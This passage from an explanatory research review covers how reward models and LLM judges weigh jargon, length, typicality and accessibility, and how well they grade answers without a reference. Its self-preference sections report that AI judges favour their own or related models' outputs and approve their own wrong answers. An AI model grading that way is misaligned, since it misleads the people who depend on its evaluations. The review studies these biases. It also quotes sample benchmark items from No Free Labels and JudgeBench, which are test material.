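Most of this influence came from the amount of text. The number of different words in an answer had an average influence of 0.16 on unseen pairs, compared with 0.06 for syllables per word. The reward models were also more likely to agree with the rater when the rater's choice had longer words. But syllables are a poor measure of jargon, because an everyday word like "unfortunately" (five syllables) can be longer than a technical one like "zenith" (two).

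These reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and on unseen pairs they picked the rater's choice 63% of the time in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Better reward models may rely less on crude rules. A smaller experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results, but commercial reward models can be far larger. The estimates are also only associations, because nobody rewrote the answers to change one feature at a time.

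If larger reward models do share the rule, adding specialist terms to a full explanation would not lower an answer's reward and might raise it a little. But an answer that replaced three sentences of explanation with one exact term would lose the credit for those sentences. Experts often write this way for one another, so their answers may lose reward for being short even if a reward model doesn't penalize their vocabulary.

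### What 21 LLM judges notice, and what they weigh

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured technical language in much finer detail than either of these studies did. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges choose the better answer in each pair. They also asked every judge which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as technicality, readability and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and kept the verdict only if it stayed the same. The judges ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and several were released in 2026.

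Cao and colleagues then modeled each judge's overall choice as a weighted sum of its verdicts on the attributes:

P(judge prefers A) ≈ sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge finds more of the attribute in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent verdict. Each w is the attribute's weight, and b is a constant.

The table combines two analyses. The first column of figures shows how accurately the datasets' own labels, which come from people, AI models or benchmarks, can be predicted by always choosing the answer with more of the attribute. A figure above 50% means that the labels tend to favor the attribute. The second column comes from predicting the judges' choices. It shows the average size of each attribute's weight, scaled so that an average attribute has a weight of 1, but not whether the judges favor the attribute. The last column shows how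 often two judges agree about an attribute when they have chosen different winners.

| Attribute | Accuracy in predicting the datasets' labels | Weight in the judges' own choices | Agreement between judges who chose different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 63.7% | 0.51 | 93.3% |
| Linguistic complexity | 63.1% | 0.46 | 91.3% |
| Difficulty | 60.2% | 0.71 | 83.8% |
| Readability | 62.0% | 0.83 | 67.8% |
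| Terminological precision | 70.8% | 0.73 | 79.1% |
| Factual accuracy | 73.7% | 1.15 | 64.2% |
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 | 66.0% |

The labels favor answers that are more technical, complex and difficult, and they also favor answers that are more readable. Both can be true because the analysis takes one attribute at a time, and a thorough answer may be both more technical and more readable than a careless one. These figures make it unlikely that the labels contain a large general penalty for technical language. They don't show that technical language earns a reward by itself, because the thorough answer may win for other reasons.

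The judges' own choices depended little on technicality after the model controlled for the other 86 attributes. Technicality's weight was about half the average and roughly an eighth of the weight of final-answer correctness. This weight may be somewhat too low, because technicality, linguistic complexity and difficulty overlap, and the model can split a single effect among them.

The last column is the most relevant to hard questions. Judges who chose different winners still agreed 93.3% of the time about which answer was more technical, but only 66.0% about which had the correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. Random verdicts would agree 50% of the time. A few other attributes had equally low agreement, but the correctness attributes had the lowest agreement as a group.

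Part of this gap comes from how Cao and colleagues selected the cases. Correctness strongly affects which answer a judge prefers, so judges who disagree about it will often choose different winners. When judges chose the same winner, they agreed on final-answer correctness 91.9% of the time. A judge that likes an answer overall may also be more inclined to call it correct, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked off-topic texts as less factual.

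When two judges chose different winners for a pair, both gave a consistent verdict on final-answer correctness only 9.9% of the time. Some of these questions had no final answer to check. Missing verdicts matter because a weak preference for plain or technical language can decide the outcome when a scorer can't check the answer. Suppose that, in the formula, correctness has a weight of 2 and technicality has a weight of 0.5 in favor of the more technical answer. If A is more technical but the judge considers B correct, the sum is −1.5, and the judge prefers A with a probability of 0.18. If the judge can't tell which is correct, only the 0.5 remains, and the probability rises to 0.62.

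### When style and quality conflict

The two versions in a counterfactual pair are usually about equally correct, so a skew rate can't show whether a scorer would accept a wrong answer because of its style. Some datasets in *JudgeProfile* come closer to testing this. Choosing the wordier answer matched the label only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels depend partly on correctness, but 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences. A scorer that learned from Nectar to prefer wordier answers would often be wrong on PPE Best-of-K.

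Cao and colleagues tested a more direct conflict between quality and style, using only the RM-Bench pairs in which the benchmark rates a plain answer above a more elaborate, heavily formatted one. The 21 judges chose the plain answer 65% of the time on average. Kimi-K3, the largest judge, chose it 83.6% of the time, but Mistral-Small-24B did so only 29.7% of the time. Presentation can therefore lead many judges to choose a worse answer, but in these pairs it draws them toward elaborate answers rather than plain ones.

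None of the three studies ran the opposite test, comparing a correct technical answer with a wrong plain one. The results so far give little reason to expect that technical vocabulary alone would make the correct answer score lower than the wrong one. It might still score lower if it were also short or hard to check.

### Two ways to repair a scorer

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with additional training pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. For jargon, they selected Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained any. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer in jargon, and the winner stayed the same. They made 750 such pairs, added 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, and trained the reward models further on both.

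Average miscalibration over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Jargon was one of the two features that improved most. Its skew rate fell by 25.8 points, to almost exactly the human rate, and its miscalibration fell by 17 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 31). Length was harder to repair, and its miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Miscalibration rose slightly for list formatting and agreement with the user, but this could also be chance. The reward models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

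Without changing the judges, Cao and colleagues changed how they combined the judges' verdicts on the attributes into a choice. They fitted new weights to each dataset's labels and tested them on held-out pairs. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The RM-Bench pairs account for a good part of this gain, because a formula that just favors the plainer answer does extremely well on them. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

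With only 256 labels per dataset, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four judges that Cao and colleagues compared, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four with all the labels. The full version requires 174 questions about attributes for each pair, though a version with only six attributes kept most of the gain.

Reweighting makes a judge agree with a set of labels, whether or not those labels are right. If the people who labeled a dataset favored impressive-sounding answers, the new weights will favor those answers too. Reweighting can also make a judge worse if it was already good at finding the correct answer. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, average accuracy fell by 2.35 points, and Kimi-K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. JudgeBench supplied only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so the weights may have fit chance patterns in those pairs.

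### Needless jargon and necessary terms

Penalizing jargon is a good idea only if the scorer can distinguish needless jargon from terms that an answer needs. The rewriting method can't test this well because it depends on having a plain substitute for each term. "Hemodynamic homeostasis" has one that works for most readers, but "eigenvalue" doesn't, so the rewriting model would have to explain it, which makes the answer longer, or leave it out, which removes content. The jargon pairs therefore mostly test words that a writer could replace, and people reasonably prefer the plain version of those.

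The repair for jargon has a similar gap. It starts from pairs in which neither answer used jargon, so most of the questions probably didn't call for any. It then adds jargon only to the losing answer. A reward model could learn that jargon is bad when plain words would do, or that jargon is always bad, because both rules fit the new pairs equally well. The 250 ordinary examples may help a little. The stable RewardBench score suggests that the repair did no serious general damage, but Bharadwaj and colleagues call the score a coarse measure, and a penalty on a few specialist answers might not affect it.

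There is some evidence that existing labels already reflect the difference between precise and technical language. In *JudgeProfile*, choosing the answer with more precise terminology matched the labels 70.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for choosing the more technical answer. However, judges who chose different winners agreed less about which answer was more precise than about which was more technical, so some may have called an answer more precise because they liked it.

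A safer fix would include pairs in which the technical answer is preferred. For example, the plain answer might treat "speed" and "velocity" as the same thing in a question where direction matters. A reward model that learned to penalize all technical terms would get that pair wrong, and training would correct the model.

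## Do scorers prefer familiar wording?

Technical terms can be familiar to a language model. "Adipocyte lipolysis", for example, is rare in conversation but common in physiology papers, so tests of jargon don't show how scorers treat improbable wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who label preference pairs favor typical text even when it is no more correct, and that training can turn a mild preference into a very strong one. Labelers do seem to have a modest preference for typical text. The evidence that LLM judges share this preference is more mixed, and very little of it comes from technical questions.

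### Perplexity and typicality

A language model that reads an answer gives each token a probability, based on the question and the tokens before it. Researchers usually summarize these probabilities by averaging their logarithms:

average log-probability = [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token T)] / T

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability)

Here T is the number of tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options. Low perplexity means high typicality. Both depend on the model used to compute the probabilities, so the same answer can be more typical under one model than another.

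Adding up the logarithms without dividing by T gives the total log-probability. Every extra token lowers this total, so a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, even if its wording is predictable. Averaging removes most of this effect but can make short texts seem too improbable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first scored stories without showing the reading model the writing prompt. Without a prompt, the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later tokens to offset them. The one-word story "Silence" came out as extremely improbable, and they fixed the problem by putting the prompt in front of every story.

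### A reward with a bonus for typical text

Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward for an answer y has two main parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

The first part, r_true, is how good the answer really is. The second is a bonus for typicality. Here p_ref is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The full formula also has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out.

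Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average value of

r(y) − β log [π(y) / p_ref(y)]

where β is the strength of the pull toward the starting model. At the best policy, this quantity must be equal for all answers. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would raise the average. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

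π(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

and substituting the two-part reward gives

π(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

The bias therefore raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. The effect is stronger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model (β) is smaller.

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the power is 7. When two answers are equally correct but the starting model gives one twice as often as the other, training turns the 2:1 ratio into 2^7:1, or 128:1. The less typical answer falls from a third of the outputs to less than 1%.

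Now suppose a correct answer starts out one-quarter as likely as a wrong one. The wrong answer gets a typicality bonus of 0.6 × log 4, or 0.83 points. The correct answer must be better by more than 0.83 points to get the higher score, and by more than 0.97 points to become the likelier output, because it must also overcome its lower starting probability. Without typicality bias, it would become the likelier output if it were better by more than 0.14 points.

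When the correct answer's advantage is between 0.83 and 0.97, the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, but the trained policy still gives the wrong one more often. At an advantage of 0.9, it gives the wrong answer about twice as often as the correct one. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an advantage of 0.97 means that raters without the bias would choose the correct answer 73% of the time, so the policy could still usually give the wrong answer even when the correct one is fairly clearly better.

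### How large is the bias in the labels?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference. Its raters graded each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that had the same correctness grade, then tested whether typicality predicted which answer the raters found more helpful.

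They measured typicality with two large base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. Across all 28,283 pairs, the estimates adjusted for differences in correctness were 0.46 and 0.49.

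For four other datasets, most of which had no separate correctness grades, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. The rate was between about 52% and 62%, depending on the dataset and on the model used to measure probability. GPT-4 wrote the labels in one of the four datasets, so not all of these figures reflect human preferences.

Some of the preference for typical wording in the main estimates could be a preference for other qualities. Raters miss errors, so two answers with the same correctness grade may not be equally correct. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organized, which is a good reason to call them more helpful. The matched-pair analysis did not adjust separately for length, and longer answers may be both more predictable per token and more popular with raters.

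Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log-probability per token, but the formula for the trained policy uses the total. The two are the same only for a one-token answer. If the bonus is 0.6 times the average, then for an answer of T tokens it is 0.6/T times the total, and the power in the formula becomes 1 + α/(βT). The table shows how this changes the worked example when both answers have the same length.

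| Length of each answer | Power | A 2:1 starting ratio becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 7 | 128:1 |
| 10 tokens | 1.6 | 3.0:1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 2.1:1 |

The 128:1 ratio therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect for a paragraph of explanation. The bias can still hurt long answers, because their total probabilities often differ by far more than 2:1. If one answer's average log-probability is 0.4 higher than another's, its bonus is 0.24 points, and training multiplies its advantage over the other by about 11, which is a substantial bias but much smaller than the one in the worked example.

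### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a trained model loses variety and keeps giving nearly the same answer to a question that has many good ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one every time, about coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. A possible explanation, based on their formula, is that many coffee jokes are about equally good, so r_true is nearly the same for all of them and typicality determines which one scores highest.

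*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models that were supposed to choose among options with equal probability picked the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper links this failure to the training that makes models follow instructions.

Trained models can still produce less typical answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, without lowering factual accuracy in their tests. The result doesn't show that biased labels had suppressed those answers, since other parts of training also reduce variety, including the stage in which a model imitates example answers.

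### Do LLM judges favor predictable text?

An LLM judge can compute the probability of every answer it grades, and its verdicts may be related to that probability. This idea came from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts with human votes from Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

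Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them. They grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and checked how often each judge chose the first. Four of the six judges in the main test favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and a follow-up with Llama models gave a similar result. In most cases it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers, so familiarity seemed to matter more than authorship.

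That conclusion had a large gap because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. They also suggest that high-perplexity text may come from subjects the judge handles poorly. If so, the judge may give an improbable answer a low grade because it is weak in that subject, rather than because the wording is unfamiliar.

A more recent test supports part of the familiarity account. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families make 9,312 comparisons between answers by models from those families. No judge graded its own answers, but judges did grade answers by smaller or larger models from their own family. Judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more than the other judges did. Human labels for a subset of the pairs did not explain the difference.

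Answers from related models were also much more predictable to the judges, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They don't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. A third factor, such as a shared standard for good answers, could make a related model's text both more predictable and more likely to be favored.

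### What familiarity leaves unexplained

Comparing languages can also help separate familiarity from other biases, because models are trained on far more English than Yoruba. *Fairness or Fluency?* gave judges a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges tended to prefer the English answer when the question was in English. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity between the answers was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preferences.

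Judges also treated languages differently when the difference in perplexity was the same, and this unexplained gap was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The study rewrote each answer to match the judge's usual phrasing and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. But this creates a different problem, because a judge that can identify the right answer will tend to find it more predictable than a wrong one. Part of the correlation may therefore come from this ability rather than from bias.

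Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed outputs that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

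If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to about 1 among equally predictable outputs. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by perplexity for nine open-weight judges. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio for code was still 1.48. For answers to health questions it was 1.03, but most of these judges had shown little self-preference on health questions overall, so this result is weak evidence either way. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

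Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written a given output, and the answers separated the cases better. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. A judge may recognize its own work partly because the work is predictable, but predictability alone did not account for the bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then graded the sets. Two of the judges gave nearly every set the same one or two grades. Without those two, and after adjustments for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, overall self-preference was almost exactly zero.

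Chae and colleagues then labeled each set as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "your own selection" label raised a set's average grade by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. The blind result fits the idea that self-preference usually depends on wording, but a label can't make a set's sentences more familiar, so judges' preference for what seems to be their own work evidently can have more than one cause.

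### Following models from writer to judge

Most of these studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether training makes judges prefer typical text. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two open model families with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training. The base models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model. OLMo-2 also had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

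The model from each stage wrote very short stories, and a base model from the other family measured how surprising the stories were per token. The model from each stage also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed it each pair in both orders, recorded the probability it gave each story of being "better", and estimated how this probability changed with predictability, holding length fixed. A positive number in the last column means that the judge tended to prefer the more predictable story.

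| Stage | Surprise of its stories, compared with the base model's | Its lean as a judge, in percentage points per unit of average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | +5.7 |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuning | −9.2% | +4.8 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | +6.4 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | +6.9 |
| Zephyr base | – | −2.4 |
| Zephyr fine-tuning | −24.9% | −2.3 |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −7.6 |

The writing became clearly more predictable, but the judging barely shifted toward predictable stories. Two typical stories differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 units, so the lean toward the more predictable one grew by an estimated less than one percentage point. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, and the true growth could be larger, up to about 3 points for an average pair and 5 for the most unequal pairs. Most of the leans in the table, including all of Zephyr's, could also be due to chance.

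Nearly all of the drop in surprise came from fine-tuning, before either family had trained on any preference pairs. This is evidence against biased labels being the main reason for more predictable writing in these two families, but it is not decisive, because the writing was still more familiar to each family's fully trained model after DPO. The loss that Zhang and colleagues describe may therefore be real but not the largest.

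The judges in this study were small and had other weaknesses. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more "creative" instead of "better", the fine-tuned Zephyr model chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time. No judge reliably detected that a story had been written for a different prompt. A much stronger judge might prefer typical text, which these models did not, or it might favor such text even less than they did.

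### Why improbable text is often worse

A language model gives low probability to unusual but good writing, and also to misspellings, contradictions and sudden changes of subject. A scorer that penalizes only bad writing will therefore appear to penalize improbable writing, so a correlation between grades and perplexity can't show whether a scorer penalizes improbability itself.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get around this by producing pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They used the fully trained Zephyr model and three methods:

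- They asked it for a response that it would give with less than 10% probability. Its stories became no less predictable, apparently because it turned to stock melodrama such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.
- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. The stories became much less predictable, but in a blind reading of four pairs they scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and their ordinary counterparts all scored 5. In one of them, a map showed a river that had not existed for centuries, and a character then asked why it was missing from the map.
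- They picked the more and less predictable stories from an ordinary batch. In the four most unequal pairs, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2, because their plots contradicted themselves.

The two researchers read the stories blind and preferred the more predictable one in 6 of the 8 pairs. A judge with the same preferences would not have been biased. Because the less predictable stories failed to meet the minimum standard they had set, the researchers did not run the judges on the pairs. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how often improbable stories are bad, but they show how easily an experiment could mistake good judgment for a bias toward typical text.

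Very predictable text can also be bad. For example, a model stuck repeating a phrase gives each repetition a high probability. Perplexity, whether high or low, is therefore an unreliable guide to quality. A fair test of whether scorers prefer familiar wording needs independent evidence that the improbable version is just as good.

### What this means for correct technical answers

Stories and chat have many acceptable answers, so a slight preference for typical text can decide which one is chosen. When a technical question has one correct answer, as it often does, correctness should separate the candidates far more than style does. Awuni and colleagues did not test code or mathematics, and they measured typicality bias in human labels and LLM judges but not in a trained reward model. None of the studies in this section compared a correct answer in unusual wording with a wrong one in typical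 wording.

Suppose two 60-token explanations differ only in one number, and a language model assigns the wrong number ten times the probability of the right one. Their average log-probabilities then differ by just 0.04. With an α of 0.6, the formula gives the wrong answer an extra 0.02 points, so raters would prefer it 50.6% of the time. A preference for typical wording is far too weak to explain why a scorer would miss a single wrong number in otherwise identical text.

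The effect is larger when the whole answer is worded unusually. Lowering an answer's average log-probability by 0.6, about one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs, would reduce its score by 0.36 points. A scorer that adds 2 points for correctness would still rank the correct answer first, but one that scores correct and incorrect answers almost the same might not.

Standard technical language may not be penalized this way. A bias toward typical text could even help the declination answer, with its stock phrases, and hurt the one about London chimneys. It would most hurt correct answers that use new notation, recently coined terms or an unfamiliar format throughout. Answers in a language that was rare in the scorer's training data are also at risk, although *Fairness or Fluency?* found that when the questions and answers were not in English, judges' accuracy fell least in mathematics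 and engineering.

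## Questions the scorer cannot answer itself

When a scorer can't determine which of two answers is correct, even a mild preference for accessible text can make a dense correct answer lose to an accessible wrong one. In experiments, LLM judges without a reference answer graded much less accurately on questions they couldn't answer themselves. This supports part of the explanation, but none of the experiments measured how easy the answers were to read, so they don't show that judges choose the more accessible answer when they can't identify the correct one.

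### How a constant preference can start to matter

Suppose a scorer gives each answer

score = 2 × (probability that the answer is correct) + 1 if the answer is accessible

where the probability is the scorer's own estimate. The table compares a dense correct answer with an accessible wrong one. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between their scores into a chance of winning.

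| Situation | Estimated probability of being correct (dense, accessible) | Score (dense, accessible) | Chance that the dense correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer can check | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 73% |
| The scorer leans the right way | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 35% |
| The scorer can't tell | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 27% |
| Smooth text misleads the scorer | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 20% |

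The weight on accessibility is the same in every row. When the scorer estimates a 0.6 chance that the dense answer is correct and a 0.4 chance for the other, it still tends to prefer the other. It tends to prefer the dense answer only if that answer's estimate is more than 0.5 higher. The last row is plausible for human raters, who tend to find easy text more believable.

When a scorer can't tell which of two answers is more likely to be correct, it is reasonable to choose the one that is easier to follow. Removing the accessibility bonus would raise the dense answer's chance of being chosen only from 27% to 50%, because the scorer would then be choosing at random. Giving the scorer a way to check correctness would raise that chance to 73%, even with the bonus.

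Comparing two correct answers can't reveal this problem, because the accessible one scores 1 point higher whether the scorer can identify both as correct (3 against 2) or can't (2 against 1).

### Grading without knowing the answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges grade answers to questions that they can and can't answer themselves. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a reference answer. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and check.

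In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. The correct expense is $7,875, nine months' share of the total cost, although she paid only $3,000 in 2023. A wrong answer of $3,000 would be easy to follow, and a scorer that couldn't apply the accounting rule might well accept it.

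Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models. Six models, the strongest being GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people who could see the reference answer labeled each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure". They had to mark an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong.

Grading was sometimes hard even with a reference. The labels released with *No Free Labels* include a conversation about the risk of a two-stock portfolio, in which one person marked GPT-4o's second answer incorrect and the other two weren't sure. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict.

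Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.78 means 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.30 means 65%.

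| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no reference | Same questions: human reference | Questions it had answered incorrectly: no reference | Same questions: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

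Without a reference, all five judges did worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. A judge that could answer a question did not always judge it well either. Yi scored 0.31 on questions it had answered correctly.

A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83. These questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as longer or more confusing answers, but GPT-4o could evidently compare the answers well enough once it had the correct one. Self-preference may explain some of the gap, since the pair may include the judge's own wrong answer, and judges approved their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

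Having a judge answer the question first is a common remedy, but it works only if the judge gets the answer right. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly. None of the five judges improved on pairs from questions it had got wrong.

### What a reference answer is worth

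A good reference can matter more than a stronger judge. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. But when the judges graded answers one at a time, Qwen with human references had a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o without references had 0.47. Qwen's advantage was much smaller in the pairwise test, where it scored 0.85 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o scored 0.82.

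Krumdick and colleagues also tried different kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. The table gives the combined kappa of the five judges.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Correct answer written by a person | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

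The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. An irrelevant reference did no harm, but a plausible wrong one led judges to reject correct answers. The judges occasionally noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

Reference answers are also sometimes wrong in practice. MT-Bench came with reference answers from GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They replaced these before running their own tests.

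Without a reference answer, some judges and reward models did no better than simple formulas that count the words an answer shares with the human reference. These reward models were among the top scorers on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, so a good score there did not guarantee that they could recognize a correct answer.

### JudgeBench

In the finance experiment, the two answers in a pair came from different models, so their style and quality could differ a lot. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these differences by taking both answers from the same model. GPT-4o answered difficult questions with known answers, drawn from exams, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests, several times each. The researchers kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

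JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they tend to be about equally accessible. This means JudgeBench mostly measures whether a judge can check an answer. It is little help in measuring how much weight the judge gives to accessibility.

One question asks how much information a noisy channel can carry when the power of its output, signal plus noise, is limited. The correct answer, 0.5 bits, subtracts the noise power to find the signal power, while the wrong answer, 0.7925 bits, treats the whole output as signal. Both use a standard formula and show their working, so a judge has to notice that one puts the wrong quantity into the formula.

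Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as an error. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 0%, and one that guesses at random each time would score about 25%. This is why some early judges scored well below 50%.

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model both scored 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, later reached 80.9%.

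Current judges do much better. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% in *JudgeProfile*, and Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which tracks published results, lists 93.3% for a system called OpenRS. Small differences between scores mean little because set-ups vary. For example, Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* lists 80.5% for DeepSeek-R1, but Tan and colleagues measured 73.1%.

These gains don't show that judges have learned to grade questions they can't answer. The JudgeBench questions haven't changed, but models have become much better at solving such questions, so a current judge can probably answer most of them itself. Some of the questions and answers may also have been in its training data. To test the original problem again, researchers would need pairs of responses to questions that current models often get wrong.

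Tan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a worse judge on questions it answered inconsistently itself. It scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers to such questions.

### When checking is easier than solving

A judge can sometimes check an answer to a problem it couldn't solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but once someone proposes 83 and 97, multiplying them is enough to confirm the answer. A claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible is much harder to check. Measuring the route is simple, but ruling out every shorter one may take as much work as solving the problem.

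Tan and colleagues compared how well four models solved the JudgeBench questions with how well they judged the pairs. For three of the models, the two overall scores were within about 2 points of each other. But all four models scored higher at judging than at solving in mathematics, and lower in coding. GPT-4o, for example, solved 58.9% of the mathematics questions and judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly. In coding, it solved 73.8% and judged 59.5% correctly.

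These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a judge chooses between two answers while a solver often has to produce one, but the difference between mathematics and programming is still informative. Two written solutions to a mathematics problem may match until one step, and a judge can concentrate on that step, as in the channel example. A program can look correct and fail only on an unusual input that the judge would have to think of.

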